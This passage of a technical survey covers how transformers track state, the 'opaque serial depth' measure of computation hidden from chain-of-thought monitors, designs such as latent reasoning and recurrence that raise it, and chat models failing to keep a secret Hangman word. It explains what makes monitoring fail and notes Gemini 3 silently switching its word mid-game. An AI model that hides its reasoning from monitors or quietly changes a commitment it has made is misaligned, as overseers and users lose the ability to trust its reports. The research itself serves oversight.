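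Suppose instead that the model sees at most the last 256,000 tokens and always picks the most probable next one. Its choice then depends only on what is in that window, so the loop is a finite automaton. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has up to about 10¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Like a laptop, it has too many states for their number to be the limit in practice, but its window fills up. If each swap and each order takes one token, the window has room for 128,000 swaps. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 25 tokens per swap, and at that rate the window has room for at most about 10,000.

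Deleting old steps solves this for the cups. Once the model has written a new order, it no longer needs the previous one. If software removes the old order and passes in the swaps one at a time, a model with a window of a few tokens can track five cups through any number of swaps. The same method works for any finite automaton whose state fits in the window.

Deleting steps is riskier for the Turing machine. The machine may have written the symbol on a square a million steps ago, and deleting that step would lose the symbol, so the model first has to copy out what it still needs. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction already ends with such a copy, in which the model writes out the machine's output tape one square at a time.

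Suppose the machine uses 1,000 squares and runs for a million steps. A complete record takes a million tokens. If the model instead writes a fresh copy of the tape after every 1,000 steps and software then deletes everything older, the context only has to hold the old copy, 1,000 steps and the new copy, which is not much more than 3,000 tokens. The model writes about two million tokens in total. The context needed then grows with the memory the computation uses, not with its running time, which can be far greater. For example, a counter with 20 binary digits takes more than a million steps to run through all its values. Deleting the record without first writing a copy destroys the state, as can happen when chat software drops a model's reasoning between turns.

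An external file removes the remaining limit. The model reads one symbol, looks up what to write and where to move, and software carries out the command on the file. The window then holds only the machine's current state and one symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal mention that Dale Schuurmans used an external memory in a similar proof in 2023. With an unlimited file, the deployed system is Turing complete. This is weak evidence of the model's own computational power, because a small lookup table could do its part. The unlimited memory is in the file, and a real disk is finite as well.

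### From suitable weights to trained ones

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't show that transformers can learn to use written steps. Still, there is reason to expect written steps to make learning easier. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin found in 2024 that a transformer can represent parity on long inputs only with very finely tuned weights, because every bit affects the answer. If the model writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous parity and the next bit.

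Li and colleagues tested whether written steps help because they add depth or because they give the model more examples of correct partial results. In one condition, the model wrote the running result and read it back. In another, it had to predict the same results at the input positions but could not read them back. On sequences of rearrangements of five objects, shallow models did well only in the first condition. In the second, their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five objects.

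Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in their exercises. Three-layer models trained on written step-by-step solutions scored almost perfectly, while models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%. After training on expressions with up to 15 operations, the step-by-step model still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. It also scored above 95% when 30% of the training solutions lacked a step and contained a wrong token.

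Huang and colleagues also proved that training finds such a solution. Their transformer has one layer, standard softmax attention and no positional encodings, and is trained by gradient descent on correct written steps. The input links variables by operations, for example b = −a and c = −b with a = 1, and the model writes their values in order, b = −1 and then c = 1.

How far this skill extends beyond the training length depends on the operations. In addition modulo 6, exactly one operation leads from any value to any other; for example, only adding 3 leads from 2 to 5. After training on short problems of this kind, the model provably solves much longer ones, up to length dᶜ, where d is the longest length in the setting studied and c is a constant between 0 and 1. When the model tracks one cup among five, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move the cup from place 1 to place 2. These alternatives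 act as distractors and leave attention less focused on the relevant step, so the model solves only problems that are longer than the training problems by a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the model can train itself to solve longer problems. In each round, it solves problems twice as long as those it has learned, then trains on its own solutions. About ten rounds take it from a length of 2 to around 1,000. Experiments with addition modulo 6 and with five objects matched both predictions.

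By the paper's definition, writing the whole row of cups belongs to the easier kind, because exactly one rearrangement turns one row into another. The theorem therefore suggests that a model should write the whole row even if the question is only about cup A. The paper's main experiment on five objects used the harder kind.

All these models learned from correct written steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues asked whether a model can discover the steps when training rewards only the final answer. Their task requires following one of two chains of links to its end, and a model can earn the same reward in many ways. It can follow the chain link by link, or it can move back and forth, mostly backward, for any number of steps and still nearly always finish at the right end.

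They prove that if enough training examples start close to the end of a chain, reinforcement learning nevertheless finds the direct route in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially. The model then also solves examples that start far away, even if training contained none. Without enough examples that start close to the end, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. Presumably a model that starts far from the end and moves at random is about as likely to finish in the wrong chain as in the right one, so the reward carries almost no information.

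The proof covers a model with one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and assumes that the model starts with some slight ability. Learning again depended on easy examples in experiments that dropped some of these simplifications, and in others that trained Qwen models on mathematical problems.

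## Hidden serial computation: measurements on Gemma 3 and proposals for recurrent transformers

A transformer's written steps serve as its state, and people can read them. Developers already use one model to scan another's chain of thought for signs of cheating or misuse. This monitoring is more dependable if a model can't do long step-by-step work without writing it down. A standard transformer can do only a limited amount of such work unwritten, because a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring that amount by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can run without passing through something people can read.

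### Counting operations in a toy network

To calculate this depth, we draw the model's computation as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Gates can run at the same time, so adding four numbers takes two rounds and adding 1,024 takes ten. We then mark the points that people can read, normally the tokens in a language model, and find the longest path from one such point to the next.

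Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is at most a fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a shallow circuit could do almost any computation with a giant lookup table.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a feedforward network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

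| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply, ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, ReLU | 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |

The total is 9. Suppose we run this network 100 times and feed each output back in as the next input. The opaque serial depth is still at most 9 if people can read every output, but the bound rises to 900 if they can read only the last one.

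### The figures for Gemma 3

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network itself is such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out these bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of openly available Google models. T is the number of tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum length |
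|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the length of the path. In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens. The other four each sum over the whole text twice, once to normalise the attention weights and once to average the values. Doubling the text adds one serial operation to each of these sums, so it adds eight to the path.

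The researchers also published a program that calculates such bounds automatically. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the program to study mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts run in parallel, so they add weights without lengthening the serial path. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a design that uses 11 billion parameters per token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth.

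The comparison is uneven because the mixture-of-experts design had 28 layers and a 512-token input, while Gemma had 48 layers and 128,000 tokens. By the hand formula, the difference in length accounts for only 128 operations, but the difference in layers has a large effect. A later measurement gave the opposite result. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the same program on Gemma 4 and got 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, but 13,750 for an ordinary one with 31 billion. They attribute the higher figure to a sorting step that groups tokens by expert and later restores their order. This step only makes the software efficient, but the program counts it as depth. Neither comparison shows how the experts themselves affect depth.

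### Designs that hide more steps

The next table shows how the upper bound grows for different designs. L is the number of layers, D the width of the network and K the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable vectors | K × L × (log T + log D) |
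| Model with an unreadable permanent memory | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

In a recurrent network, a path can go up to the next layer at most L times and across to the next token at most T times, so its length is at most L + T. Reasoning in vectors raises the bound more. In COCONUT, a 2024 design, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so the path goes through all the layers again at every step. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 such steps, the bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

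Some recurrent models have less opaque serial depth than the table suggests. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that linear recurrences such as Mamba and DeltaNet have an equivalent parallel form. Opaque serial depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit, so these models are only moderately deeper than a transformer, even if the software runs them one token at a time.

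The measure also applies to deployed systems. An agent that saves notes as text, or exchanges text messages with other agents, has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass. If it instead saves vectors that people can't read and uses them in later computation, its opaque depth can grow each time it reads and writes them.

### Deciding what people can read

All these figures depend on which points we mark as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user's judgement. Sheffield and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule. An output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

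- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- Developers have not directly altered the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, but it ignores the effects of ordinary later training. If reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and the measured depth stays low.

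Sheffield and colleagues also let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can often replace several. By their count, the depth of Gemma 3 1B is at most 1,954, less than half the earlier bound for the same model. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they are counted under the same rules. Under these rules, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of such models to double every three to four years if recent trends continue.

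DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, shows how much the choice of readable points matters. It doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that averages the vectors of all possible tokens according to their predicted probabilities. If we treat these vectors as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If we treat them as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The higher figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

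Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry hidden information. They erased the differences between all tokens with a predicted probability below 3%, and the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text, so most of what the model passed on was a guess at that text.

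Yet someone who reads only the final text can miss a step. In one example, the model had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following numbers, and only then replaced it, so the final answer omitted a digit needed to produce it.

Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because they have a rule against new kinds of output and its vectors break it. They doubt that tools for interpreting vectors can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect these tools to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues caution that their result may depend on how Google trained DiffusionGemma.

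### What an upper bound leaves open

Gemma 3 1B's depth of 4,490 is larger than the number of reasoning steps it performs before each token, because even adding up the 1,152 numbers in one of its vectors takes 11 rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, is an extreme case. Each of its 61 layers runs two long series of normalisation steps, which together add about 12,200 operations to the path. But each series works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can do little or no reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

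The true depth may also be far below the bound, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Even when a network needs its full depth, training may not have taught it to use that depth for reasoning.

A low bound also doesn't rule out every kind of hidden work. One of Sheffield and colleagues' gates can merge two rearrangements of five cups, so a circuit can combine a million swaps in 20 rounds by merging them in pairs. Gemma is more than deep enough for this, but whether it can do it depends on its other resources and its training. The bound matters more for tasks with no known shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of finding the best plan in a world with random events, which low-depth circuits can't do if some widely believed conjectures are true.

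Readable tokens show only parts of a computation, and people still have to infer the procedure that connects them. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning.

### The result is in the wrong layer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a transformer's limited depth as useful for oversight. A month later, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, described it as a defect. The paper argues that a transformer can't keep updating a state from token to token, because each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the last and the layers run out.

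They acknowledge that some updates have shortcuts, such as combining them in pairs. But they see another problem that arises after only one or two inferences. If the model reaches a conclusion in layer 6, the first six layers can't read it at any later token.

They illustrate this with a 2025 conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In it, Fred takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Asked whether he should wear boots or sandals, the model answered as if he were at a river bank. Asked whether he would find an ATM at this bank, it said this was highly likely and did not mention that the meaning of "bank" had changed.

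Mozer and colleagues explain this by saying that the model works out "river bank" only in its deeper layers. When it processes the question about the ATM, the lower layers still have the ambiguous word "bank", and "ATM" biases them towards the financial meaning. In earlier work on Gemma 2 9B, Mozer, Michael Lepori and Asma Ghandeharioun found that the vector for such a word represents one meaning only deep in the network, and that the model makes errors when it needs the meaning sooner.

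That study is better evidence than the conversation. The model's first answer contained the words "river bank", which were available even to the lowest layer when the next question arrived, so lack of access can't fully explain the mistake. Mozer and colleagues add that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer models are much less prone to this error.

### Where the loops go

Mozer and colleagues propose adding recurrence to transformers, but caution that not every loop helps. They classify designs by whether the loop runs over depth, from a deep layer back to a shallow one, or over steps, from one input position to the next. They also classify them by how many input tokens the model takes in per recurrent step.

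| Direction | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | looped transformer | Recirculation | no example found |
| Steps | block-recurrent transformer | Mamba, DeltaNet | DeltaProduct |
| Both | recurrent memory transformer | feedback transformer, full-bandwidth transformer | COCONUT |

A design in the table may still be unable to track some kinds of state. Mamba, for example, cannot track five cups at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ.

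A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. With 30 layers and four rounds, it behaves like a 120-layer transformer that uses each layer's weights four times. All positions go through each round together, so each update to a state must still happen in a higher layer of this 120-layer network than the previous update. This allows at most 120 successive updates instead of 30. More rounds raise the limit, but any fixed number of rounds still imposes one.

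Recirculation, a design that Mozer and others published in August 2026, also loops only over depth, but does so between tokens. Each time a new token arrives, every earlier position sends signals from its deep layers back to its shallow ones. The next token can then use the result starting from its shallow layers, so the state no longer has to move up through the layers.

Experiments with other designs support the distinction. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) tested models on videos of shuffled cups. One version ran the whole model twice, which "adds depth but no state transitions over time". It scored 57.4% on one benchmark and 31% and 42% on two sets of longer games. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tested a model that instead passes results from one token to the next through its upper layers. After 256 swaps of five objects, eight times the training length,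 this model gave the correct final order in 97.3% of cases, compared with 0.85% for an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers. Guessing among the 120 possible orders would be correct in 0.83% of cases.

The obstacle is training time. According to the shell-game paper, recurrence at every token makes each training step about 50 times slower. Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding the loops later, or updating the state only once per sentence or block of text. Updating less often can reduce accuracy on some tasks. When *Recurrent Looped Transformer* passed its state on only every four tokens, accuracy on 64 bits of parity stayed at 99%, but accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 19.6%.

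Some commercial models may already loop over their layers. The chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, and some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but they say the cause of the change is unclear.

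### Cheaper tracking or a readable record

Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as choosing the meaning of a word. They argue that it suits a calculus problem, but that a reader doesn't have to keep restating how two characters in a novel are related. They think recurrent activity inside the network could update such "mundane state information" without "wasteful computation steps" or filling up the context window. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures" because this computation isn't written out, whereas people can now follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought.

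The conflict is sharpest in designs that feed deep results back at every token. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) combines the top layer's last vector with the token just chosen to form the next input. It lists "relieving the pressure to verbalize intermediate state" as a benefit, but monitoring relies on that pressure. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also gives later tokens access to the outputs of individual layers. Such a model may still write a chain of thought, but this does not lower its opaque depth, because a long path through the vectors remains.

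For everyday state, the choice is less stark than either side suggests. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can track five cups through any number of swaps, and allowing those eigenvalues does not increase the depth of its parallel form. It therefore provides much of the tracking that Mozer and colleagues want, with the moderate increase in depth that Sheffield and colleagues assign to all DeltaNets. Sheffield and colleagues find that increase somewhat worrying in Kimi K3, but far less worrying than feeding whole vectors back at every token.

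Developers could also have an agent track its budget in hidden state and print the figure after each purchase. An auditor could then check each figure against the receipts, but the figures would not show why the agent made a purchase. If that reasoning also ran through the hidden state, there might be no written record of it.

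## The Hangman test: can a chat model keep a choice it has not written down?

A model can use written reasoning as state only while the text is in its input. The standard chat interface deletes a model's private reasoning after each reply, although some products now keep it. When the reasoning is deleted, the next reply depends only on the public conversation, meaning the messages the user can see.

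In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and draws a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host shows where each one occurs. A model playing host can choose a word in its private reasoning, but if the software deletes that reasoning, the word is lost before the first guess.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 changed its word during a game, which the researchers could see because its interface shows summaries of its reasoning. The model chose "galaxy" and drew six blanks. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the new reasoning gave the word as "jungle", and the model answered no. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept playing without a stored word. When the researchers asked directly whether the word appeared anywhere in the conversation, all three models acknowledged that they had no stored word.

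### The theorem and its proof

Baldelli and colleagues set out to prove that no public-only chat agent can host Hangman properly. Such an agent may reply at random, but the probabilities of its replies depend only on the public conversation so far, H, and the player's new message, x.

In the tasks they consider, the host privately picks a secret s from a list. A fixed rule R(s, H, x) then gives the correct reply to every message. The host should meet two conditions:

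- **Consistency:** for some fixed secret s, every reply equals R(s, H, x).
- **Secrecy:** until the rules of the game leave only one possible secret, the public conversation also fits at least one other.

The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose the board shows _ _ a _ _ _. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By secrecy, at least two words fit the board, such as "planet" and "dragon".
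2. Some guess separates them. If the player guesses R, the correct reply is "no" for "planet" and _ r a _ _ _ for "dragon".
3. The public conversation is the same for both words, so the agent's reply has the same probabilities in both cases.
4. Consistency requires "no" with certainty in one case and _ r a _ _ _ with certainty in the other, which is impossible.

Choosing between the two replies at random doesn't help, because the host would then sometimes be wrong whichever word it had picked. An agent without memory faces the same problem at the junction of the T-maze.

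### A host that always picks "planet"

The theorem is false as stated. A host that always uses the word "planet" is a counterexample. It stores nothing between turns and applies the rule to "planet" each time. Its replies depend only on H and x, so it is a public-only agent. It is consistent because its replies all match one fixed secret. It also meets the secrecy condition, as does any host that follows the rule and adds no hints, because the board fits other words until the player's guesses rule them out.

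The word can change from game to game. Suppose a host has a numbered list: 0 "planet", 1 "dragon", 2 "jungle", 3 "galaxy". It counts the letters in the player's opening message, divides by 4, and uses the remainder to pick the word. "Let's play Hangman" has 15 letters, so the word is "galaxy". "Let's play Hangman again" has 20, so the word is "planet". The opening message stays in the public conversation, so the host can repeat the calculation at every turn.

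The error in the proof is in step 4, which requires the host to be right both when the secret is "planet" and when it is "dragon". The definition of consistency requires only that the replies match one secret. For the host that always picks "planet", the secret is never "dragon".

The definition, read literally, also allows a host that has no secret word and improvises its replies, as long as some word always fits them. Gemini 3 described its own play this way and called it "Schrödinger's Hangman". A player who sees only one game can't tell such a host from one that chose a word at the start.

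The theorem needs an extra premise that some conversation H can occur with either of two secrets, s and s′, and that R(s, H, x) and R(s′, H, x) differ for some next message x. With this premise, both cases in step 4 can occur and the proof works. The corrected theorem is that a public-only agent can't make a choice that the public conversation leaves open and then reliably stick to it.

This is a stronger kind of secrecy, in which even a player who knows exactly how the host works can't deduce the word. Cryptographers usually require the same thing, assuming that an opponent knows the method and lacks only the key. The two hosts above don't meet this standard, because anyone who knows their method can deduce the word.

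Baldelli and colleagues come close to the counterexample in an appendix. They report that models often picked the same secrets, with GPT-OSS 120B most often choosing "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B "python". They add that a model that always chose the most probable token would pick only one secret for a given prompt. But they do not apply this to the theorem, and the revised paper still states the theorem without the extra premise.

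Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, had built the premise into a definition ten months earlier. They define a "thought" as hidden information that influences a model's output and is not a deterministic function of its visible input. This excludes fixed habits, which they compare to reflexes. Their conclusion then follows in one line. A transformer's internal state is a function of its input tokens, so

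I(state; output | tokens) = 0

The left side, called conditional mutual information, measures how much the state would help someone predict the output if they already had the tokens.

They also explain why a chat model is unlikely to behave like the host that always picks "planet". In rock paper scissors, training teaches a model the range of choices that different people make after the same opening, rather than one person's choice. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because "what did you choose?" and "what is your choice?" may still produce different answers. The letter-counting host avoids the problem because it calculates its choice from the opening message alone.

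### Forking the conversation

To test whether a model has settled on a secret word, Baldelli and colleagues make copies of the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they ask whether a different candidate word is the secret, and the model must answer yes or no. All five candidates fit the conversation, and one of them is the word revealed in the first copy. The model passes if it confirms that word, rejects the other four and has not given the secret away earlier.

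A model that makes up its answer separately in each copy will rarely pass. If it answers yes to each candidate with probability p, it passes with probability p(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at about 8% when p is 1/5.

The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models, running 50 conversations for each combination of model, task and memory system. The next table gives the percentage of Hangman conversations that passed.

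| What the host can read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Mem0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| A-Mem | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| LightMem | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| All earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, model decides when to update | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

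Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS save information from conversations and retrieve it later. None of them helped, because in this experiment they built their memories from the public conversation, so a host that used them was still a public-only agent. Mem0, for example, had recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter h and had asked for six lives, but not the secret word. A product that also saved the private reasoning could have stored the word, so this result doesn't show that retrieval is the wrong kind of memory.

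The private notes are a short text that the model can read but the player cannot. In one conversation they contained the word "planet", the board and the letters guessed so far. The notes were usually under 100 tokens long, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. They worked better when the software required an update after every turn than when it left updates to the model. The scores in the table are for the simplest method, which rewrites all the notes each time. With a method that edits individual lines, GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 76% to 30%.

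The researchers forked GPT-OSS 120B's conversations after two, four, six and eight turns, and the pattern was the same each time. The notes scored 96–98%, the full reasoning 94–100% and the public conversation alone 8–18%. The full reasoning had scored only 82% in the main experiment, so results from 50 conversations can vary noticeably.

### A hidden illness

In the second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and answers questions about symptoms. The results were less tidy:

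| What the host can read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 18 |
| A-Mem | 4 | 32 | 12 | 28 |
| LightMem | 0 | 38 | 10 | 10 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| All earlier reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Private notes, model decides when to update | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

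Baldelli and colleagues write that the memory products do no better than plain models, but GPT-OSS 120B passed in 25 of 50 conversations with Mem0, compared with 13 of 50 without it. The higher pass rate may come from habit, because the model strongly preferred sarcoidosis as its hidden illness. If it names sarcoidosis in one copy, confirms it in another and rejects the other candidates, it passes without remembering anything. The fork test can't distinguish this from memory, for the same reason that the theorem fails. The gap could also be luck, because the samples are small and the two tables allow 32 such comparisons between a product and a plain model.

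Qwen3 32B did badly even when it could read all its earlier reasoning, because it often revealed the illness during the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that safety training made it favour openness over secrecy, but didn't test this.

The other models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected all five candidates, including the one it had named in the other copy of the conversation. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the illness task, but often confirmed several words in Hangman. In some conversations, a model denied the secret it had revealed and confirmed a different one.

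A model that stores a secret may still leak information about it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word in the prompt, told five frontier models not to reveal it and asked them for a story. The word never appeared, but it influenced the topics, images and settings. A second model choosing between two possible secrets picked the right one up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such stories could still meet the theorem's secrecy condition, because they fit more than one word.

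### Missing information and missing computing power

The limit on tracking five cups concerns computing power, because the list of swaps determines the final order. In Hangman, the input doesn't determine the answer. If the public conversation leaves "planet" and "dragon" equally likely, then after a guess that separates them, no network can match the deleted word more than half the time, however many layers it has. An LSTM would do no better, because within one call it builds its state from the same public messages. The corrected theorem therefore needs no conjecture about circuits. The limit applies to the deployed system, and in particular to what the software passes from one call to the next.

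The missing information can be tiny, since 14 bits can identify one of 10,000 words. The system could keep them in a note, in saved reasoning or in a recurrent state that the server stores between calls. Jahrens and Martinetz propose putting a random vector at the start of each conversation and training the model to make the same choice whenever the vector is the same. This resembles the letter-counting host, with the vector in place of the opening message. The choice is unpredictable, but the system has to store the vector.

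As another remedy, Gemini 3 suggested printing a hash of the word at the start. A hash is a code that is easy to calculate from the word but hard to reverse. A short program could still find the word almost instantly by calculating the hashes of 10,000 words and looking for a match. The player could run such a program, so the word would no longer be safe. A language model without tools would probably fail at this calculation, so as host it would have the information to recover the word but lack the computing power.

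An agent that negotiates a price has the same problem as the Hangman host. If it decides in private reasoning to pay no more than €150 and the software deletes that reasoning, it may choose a different limit in the next round. By contrast, a purchasing agent can recalculate its remaining budget from the receipts as long as they are in its input.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to keep the old reasoning and see whether the agent does better. In the locked-files task of Mouseli and Moayedi, the history contains every change to the locks, so the agent can always work out which files are locked. Keeping earlier reasoning added little when the agent also reasoned before each action. It helped more in longer episodes and when the agent acted without new reasoning. Giving the agent an accurate table of the locks did not replace that reasoning.

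*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted an agent's reasoning partway through an office task. The agent's score fell from 0.87 to 0.81, and it wrote about four times as much new reasoning as when it kept the old. In another test, where the agent had already saved the relevant code to disk, deleting its reasoning left the score unchanged, but it wrote two and a half times as much. The saved code apparently preserved the information the agent needed, and it could work out the rest again with more reasoning.

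### Guess-the-number and other games

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), Huang, Sun and colleagues tested unstated choices with a simpler game. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then inserted a ready-made reply saying that the model had done so, and asked whether it was a particular number. They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations.

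If a model picks 3 in 20% of conversations and answers honestly, it says yes to "is it 3?" 20% of the time. The same holds for the other numbers, so the ten yes rates must add up to 1. Seven of the models always said no, so their total was 0. Saying no is the safest guess, since any particular number is probably wrong. When models said yes, it was disproportionately often to 7, which is also a popular choice among people.

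A total far from 1 rules out an honest, fixed choice, but a total close to 1, which three models had, doesn't prove one. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 for ten numbers, but 2.18 for three and 0.08 for twenty. With less random sampling, it said yes to 7 about 90% of the time and almost never to any other number except 6, for a total of 0.985. A model that always picks 7 would get exactly 1 without any memory, and so would one that says yes at random a tenth of the time.

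In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The game ended early if no object on a list of 60 fitted all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after about 41 questions on average and never got through all 250. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and got through all 250 in 13.5% of games.

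A control experiment by Huang and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that the main difficulty is keeping a hidden object in mind. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. Most of those failures can't be due to losing track of the object.

Their third test is a magic trick. They ask the model to think of four numbers, then to copy, move and remove them, and to set one aside. At the end, it must name the last number left and the one it set aside, which always match if it has followed the instructions. Without written reasoning, most of the models succeeded less than 6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150 attempts.

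That success doesn't require the model to remember its original numbers. All the instructions are still in the conversation, so it can pick four new numbers at the end and work through the trick. It could even answer "7" to both questions without doing any of the steps. A model that fails this test has all the information it needs, unlike the Hangman host.

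## Long-running agents: what they store and how well they track themselves

A model hosting Hangman loses its secret word when the software deletes the model's private reasoning. A commercial agent may have the same problem, depending on the model and its settings, though the main providers now keep more of this reasoning than they used to. An agent's software can preserve information between model calls, between a user's messages, and between sessions that may be weeks apart.

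| What the system holds | How long it can last | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool results | the whole conversation | clearing, a summary, a new session |
| Key-value cache | while the start of the text stays the same | any edit to that text |
| Private reasoning | one turn or the whole conversation, depending on the model | clearing, a summary, a switch of model family |
| Summary of older turns | until the next summary | the next summary, a new session |
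| Memory files | across sessions | deletion or overwriting |

Either the developer or the provider can store the conversation. Google's *Interactions API* lets a developer resend the whole history each time, or send only the new message with an identifier for the previous exchange. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a similar identifier.

### Reasoning, summaries and notes

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep private reasoning from earlier turns by default, whereas earlier OpenAI models received only the current turn's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and all models numbered 4.6 or higher keep earlier reasoning, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models do not. Gemini models return an encrypted "thought signature", which the customer's program sends back with the conversation history. Google's *Thought signatures* says that Gemini 3 rejects a request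 if a required signature is missing from a tool call in the current turn. Leaving one out of an ordinary reply causes no error but may make later answers worse.

This reasoning is less portable than the visible messages. OpenAI's system omits it when a developer switches to another model family. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that some accounts get an error if they change anything before the reasoning, unless they agree to drop the reasoning. Anthropic introduced this check to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models.

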